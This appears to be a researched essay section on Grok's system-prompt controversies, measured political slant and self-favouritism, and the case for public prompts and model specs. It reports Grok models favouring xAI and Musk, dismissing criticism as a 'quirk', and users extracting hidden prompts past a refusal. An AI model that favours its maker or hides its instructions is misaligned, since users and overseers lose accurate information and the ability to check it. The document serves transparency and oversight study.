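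The change in Grok's answer about Musk is weaker evidence than the July prompts, because its cause is unknown and it rests on one reporter's questions. The new answer may also have been no less truthful than the old one. It is hard to identify the biggest spreader of misinformation on a network with hundreds of millions of users, so Grok's earlier certainty may have been unjustified. The change is still suspicious because it favored Musk and came soon after xAI had disowned a rule with a similar effect.

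### Measurements of Grok's slant

Most tests of Grok's politics in 2025 and 2026 do not show a consistently right-wing chatbot. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, describes a test in which the Washington Post asked six models more than two dozen political questions and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave even more wholly left-leaning ones. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of wholly left-leaning answers as 40 percent for Grok 4.3, 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 7 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

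Grok gave only the right-leaning side on trans rights, which matches Musk's public position. The Decoder took this as a sign that someone had intervened on that topic. That is possible, but one topic is weak evidence of intervention.

A study by Forum AI got a different result. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that researchers asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favoured the left. Part of the difference may be that the Post replaced the companies' usual system prompts with a short one of its own, and that it asked about policy rather than the news.

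Forum AI also measured accuracy, which is more relevant to truth-seeking than political slant is. Nearly 52 percent of Grok's answers about elections contained a factual error, the highest rate of the four. The rate for all four together was nearly 36 percent.

Few studies have looked at how Grok treats Musk and his companies. *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, by Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI models, concluded that Grok 4 was harsher on Musk's companies than its rivals were, but its data do not support this. The test scored answers from 0 (strongly right-wing) to 1 (strongly left-wing), and Grok averaged 0.655 overall but 0.514 on topics related to Musk. The lower score means that its answers on those topics were less left-wing, not that they were more critical of Musk.

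Finke and Casper (2026) designed a better test in *Corporate Loyalty*. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked for comment using 25 prompts, including questions about what a story implied for the company or its chief executive. Other AI models graded how favourable the answers were. Finke and Casper measured whether each company's models were more favourable to their own company than expected, based on how they discussed other companies and how other models discussed theirs. They registered the method in advance, which made it harder to pick an analysis afterwards that gave a flattering or damaging result.

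On Finke and Casper's scale, 0 means no favouritism and 1 is the theoretical maximum. xAI's models scored 0.148, the highest of the seven companies. DeepSeek's scored 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036, while Google's, Meta's and Alibaba's showed no significant effect. In one example, which Finke and Casper chose because it was unusually favourable, Grok 4.3 read a blog post about Grok searching for Musk's opinions and was asked how the user should change their behaviour towards xAI. It answered "No changes needed" and called the searches a "transient reasoning quirk".

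The study does not show that xAI intended the favouritism. It could come from a deliberate choice, a side effect of training, or the model's own tendency to protect its maker, and Finke and Casper could not tell which. At all four companies whose models showed a significant effect, the newest models were the least partial, although they may just have been better at recognising that they were being tested.

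Favouritism towards xAI does not seem to extend to every cause Musk supports. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians in Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia, with those in Wikipedia. It used a language model to estimate whether each sentence's author seemed to support conservatives or liberals. More conservative politicians had biographies that seemed to lean further right, and this trend was about twice as steep in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia.

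The study also compared 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000 with 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without his money. Grokipedia had moved the first group's biographies to the right by 0.172 on the study's scale and the second group's by 0.156, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With so few politicians, the comparison could have missed a modest bias. It also tested only whether Grokipedia favoured Musk's candidates, not how it treats Musk himself.

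## Whether public prompts are a sufficient safeguard

Babuschkin argued that the system was "working as it should" because users had been able to catch the instruction. "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason," he wrote in a post quoted by The Independent. The reason he gave was that xAI believed users should be able to see what it was asking Grok to do. According to Nolan, he also said he was glad xAI was "keeping the prompts open".

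If xAI had stopped Grok from printing its prompts, the instruction about Musk and Trump would probably have lasted longer. Mowshowitz's *Grok Grok* is scathing about the change but credits the company for making little effort to keep the prompt secret. In February 2025, though, xAI did not publish Grok's prompts, so users could see them only by getting Grok to print them.

### Extracted prompts and published prompts

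To extract a prompt, someone has to think to ask for it in a conversation where the model has received the relevant text, and then work out whether the reply is genuine. One user extracted Grok 3's system prompt the day after launch and got the same text in several new conversations, but still suspected another layer of instructions was missing.

A published prompt is easier to check than an extracted one, since anyone can read it without having to get the chatbot to reveal it. A dated history also shows when each line was added, which outsiders still don't know about the February instruction. But the company decides what goes into the published version. An extracted prompt comes from the running product, so it can reveal a line the company left out.

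Babuschkin's defence also omits that users could catch the line only after it had reached them. Anyone who missed Walls's post had no reason to suspect that Grok was ignoring sources. The risk of exposure did not deter the employee, even though users had been posting Grok's instructions on X all week.

Grok 3's system prompt also ended with an instruction never to reveal its guidelines. The Decoder wrote that this contradicted Babuschkin's claim to openness. xAI said that without such a line, Grok would too often recite its instructions to people who had not asked for them. Mowshowitz had some sympathy with this, but pointed out that xAI could have told Grok to reveal the guidelines only when a user explicitly asked.

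xAI's explanation is believable, because the line did so little to stop people who wanted the prompt. It is still awkward for Babuschkin. If Grok had obeyed the instruction as written, and treated the search prompt in the same way, users could not have found the line about Musk and Trump by asking for it. The openness he praised depended on Grok disobeying xAI.

### The GitHub repository and its gaps

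xAI started publishing its prompts in May 2025, after the South Africa replies. In the statement that VentureBeat reproduces, it promised to put them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review and comment on "every prompt change". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, describes this as a response to both the February and the May incidents. It may have been, but xAI had not taken the step after the first one.

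By November 2025, the repository held prompts for Grok 3, for Grok 4 on X and Grok.com, for the bot that replies to posts on X, and for a feature that explains posts. It also included text that xAI adds when other companies' software uses Grok.

Outsiders have used the published prompts to track xAI's changes. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) traces a week of edits to one Grok prompt in July 2025. On 9 July, xAI deleted the line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Three days later, it added a line allowing politically incorrect responses if they were well substantiated. Someone who had read only about the deletion would have thought xAI had abandoned the idea. Willison noticed an even smaller edit: xAI had added the words "even when asked" to its rule against Grok searching for information about itself.

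That same month, Willison (2025) identified a serious gap in the published prompt history in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. xAI had publicly blamed Grok's antisemitic replies on several lines in the prompt, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", but that text did not appear anywhere in the history.

The incomplete prompts on GitHub had already misled Willison. He guessed from them that the replies came from two lines, about biased media and politically incorrect claims, and added a correction after xAI named different ones. Outsiders learned that text was missing only because xAI disclosed it, which also makes a deliberate cover-up less likely.

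Willison blamed xAI's practice of updating the repository by hand. He wanted each new prompt to be published there automatically when xAI put it into use. Employees could then no longer forget to update the repository, and it would be harder for one of them to change the live prompt without changing the public copy. This would work only if it covered every prompt, including those Grok receives with search results.

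Willison's post was mainly about Grok 4 Heavy, a slower and more thorough version of Grok 4 that cost $300 a month. An anonymous subscriber had asked the model for its system prompt, and it replied that it could not show the prompt. When the subscriber asked whether the prompt contained an instruction not to reveal it, the model answered yes. This looked like a reversal of the policy Babuschkin had described in February.

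Willison then added two corrections. First, the refusal might have been a display fault. Grok's prompt apparently contained formatting tags that the website could not show properly, and another user got readable text by asking Grok to write the tags differently. Second, Grok 4 Heavy might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt by searching, so the text that user obtained may not have been Heavy's own prompt. Willison concluded that nobody outside xAI could tell. The episode is therefore poor evidence that xAI was hiding the prompt, and Grok's "yes" adds little because chatbots readily invent explanations of their own behaviour.

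### The case for publishing more than the prompt

The most developed argument for public prompts is the AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public*, which appeared soon after xAI's May announcement. The group is made up of forecasters who worry about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They argue that anyone who wants to bias a chatbot will go to the prompt first, because it is the easiest thing to change and a sentence added there takes effect at once.

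Training a model takes much longer than editing a prompt. A developer writes the values it wants in a model spec, and people and AI systems turn that document into thousands of questions with good and bad answers. The model learns from these over weeks or months. The essay calls this process "a bad match for the passing whims of an impulsive CEO". But a company with a patient plan to manipulate opinion could use training to do it, with subtler results that a published prompt would not reveal. Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions are a mild and probably unplanned example. The Decoder noted that nothing in the official prompt called for them.

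The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to publish their model specs too. It does not ask for the whole training process, which would be impractical to release and too large for outsiders to examine. The group says OpenAI and Anthropic had already more or less published their specs, and that the contents were boring, which it considers the best possible result. Under its proposal, companies could black out dangerous material, such as a list of bomb-making techniques, if they explained the omission and had outside experts vouch for it.

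A spec describes only what a developer is trying to achieve. The model may not have learned it, or the company may have trained it on something else. The essay relies on ordinary corporate law to deter outright deception. Companies could lie about car emissions or the calories in cookies, but most don't, because regulators, investors and customers punish a lie more harshly than silence. The essay also proposes legal protection for whistleblowers, similar to a bill from the US senator Chuck Grassley. An employee who knew the real spec was secret could then report it and collect a reward, and the company would face charges of securities fraud at the least.

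The argument that whistleblowers would expose a false document is fairly convincing for specs, because training involves many people over a long period and any of them could be a witness. It is much less convincing for prompts, which one or two people can change in minutes. A company that leaves a line out of its public repository can also call it an oversight, as xAI's July omission may well have been, and whistleblower laws don't help much when the omission is an oversight.

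The essay claims too confidently that nobody could tamper with a public prompt "without everyone knowing". That is true only if the public copy is complete and up to date. According to a footnote, some people thought the South Africa instruction had entered through a separate tool, in which case publishing the main prompt would not have revealed it. The same problem applies to the February instruction if it was in the search prompt.

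### Owners who steer opinion

The AI Futures Project found the South Africa replies comical but thought the February instruction could have been "more sinister". It worries that people will increasingly get their information, and perhaps their opinions, from AI systems that a few companies own. A search engine can suppress an idea by making it hard to find, but a chatbot could also talk people out of the idea and offer them a different one. The group imagines a later Grok guiding users on X towards pro-Musk opinions so naturally that nobody could be sure it was happening. Nobody has shown that Grok does this, and the February instruction was far cruder.

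The writer Max Read, quoted in Platformer, was more hopeful. He thought Musk's interventions might backfire by teaching people to treat AI with the suspicion they have for "any newspaper or cable channel". This may be true of interventions as clumsy as the one in May, but people can't learn suspicion from interventions they never notice. That is a good reason to publish prompts, even though publication has failed before.

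In the long term, the group worries about much more powerful systems. If a company's AI could dominate the economy, it would matter a great deal whether its spec required it to obey even unethical or illegal orders from the chief executive. If the spec were public, people could object beforehand.

### What users want

Neumann and colleagues presented their study in April 2026 at CHI, a conference on how people use computers. They sorted the instructions in official and leaked system prompts by topic, then surveyed 109 people about them. Participants overwhelmingly wanted transparency about these prompts. They also wanted meaningful control over them, but what they counted as meaningful depended on which part of the system's behaviour was at issue. They especially wanted prompts to respect privacy and be free from bias, and the February instruction was plainly biased.

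The survey is small, with 109 participants, and people who say they want to see a prompt may never read one. Low readership matters less than it might seem, because very few people extracted the February instruction and everyone else learned about it from their screenshots.

Neumann and colleagues also warn that users may mistake the effects of a prompt for the model's character. Anyone who got a hedged answer about Musk that weekend would probably have assumed that the evidence was mixed or that Grok was being careful.

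The study acknowledges that companies can have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Publishing a prompt may help people get around a model's safety rules or attack it with hidden instructions, and it may reveal methods the company wants to protect. None of these reasons would have justified hiding a rule about sources that criticised Musk and Trump.

### Which companies publish prompts in late 2026

Two assessments seem to conflict on whether xAI publishes its prompts. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited xAI with regularly releasing their full text. In April 2026, Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the prompts for its chat products.

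Both were probably right when they were written. As of September 2026, xAI had last updated its GitHub repository of Grok prompts on 18 November 2025, although it had updated several of its other repositories in August and September 2026. By March 2026, xAI was promoting a new model, Grok 4.20. It could have kept using the old prompts, but that is unlikely given how often it changed them in July 2025. The promise to show the public every change seems to have lapsed after about six months.

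The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, praised Anthropic for publishing both its model specs and its system prompts. It did not give xAI similar credit and gave it a D for information sharing, a category that covers much more than prompts.

Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and keeps a log of changes. This record does not cover software that connects to Claude directly, and Willison found in 2025 that it also left out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. A published prompt therefore may not show everything a model is sent.

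Like the February instruction, one of Anthropic's published prompts deals with news about the chatbot's developer. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two models to comply with US export controls. The prompt for Claude Opus 5, which Willison quoted that August, tells the model to confirm the suspension if asked, give a fair account and check for newer information. Anthropic is still telling its chatbot how to discuss Anthropic, but the prompt directs the model towards the evidence, and anyone can read the wording and object to it.

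In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba offered no transparency about their frontier models' system prompts. OpenAI was a little less secretive in practice than that finding suggests. In July 2025, Willison easily extracted the prompt for ChatGPT's study mode and got the same text several times. A few weeks later, he found that GPT-5 received a hidden prompt even when programmers supplied their own, but the model strongly resisted revealing it.

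Companies have been more open with coding tools. In July 2026, users discovered that Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, could upload whole folders of their private files to xAI. The company disabled the feature and released the tool's entire code, including its prompts. According to *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026), the main prompt did not forbid Grok from revealing it, but the prompt for the helper agents that Grok can start did. As in May 2025, xAI published its prompts when it needed to win back trust. The history of the GitHub repository suggests that this kind of openness declines once the pressure eases.

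### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes much of what the AI Futures Project wants. Under the measure that the Future of Life Institute quotes, companies that sign the code must provide the system prompt and describe how they intend a model to behave, including its principles, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. But signing is voluntary, and this information goes into a Model Report, which the measure does not require companies to publish.

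Neumann and colleagues report that some governments also require AI vendors to disclose system prompts for compliance purposes. Such a rule can help the authority that receives the prompt, but it doesn't let users check their chatbot's instructions.

Short-lived changes are a problem for all such rules. The February line was live only briefly, so a report filed when xAI released Grok 3 would not have included it. To catch such a change, a rule would have to cover every edit to every prompt as it goes live, and someone outside the company would have to compare the disclosed text with what the chatbot receives.
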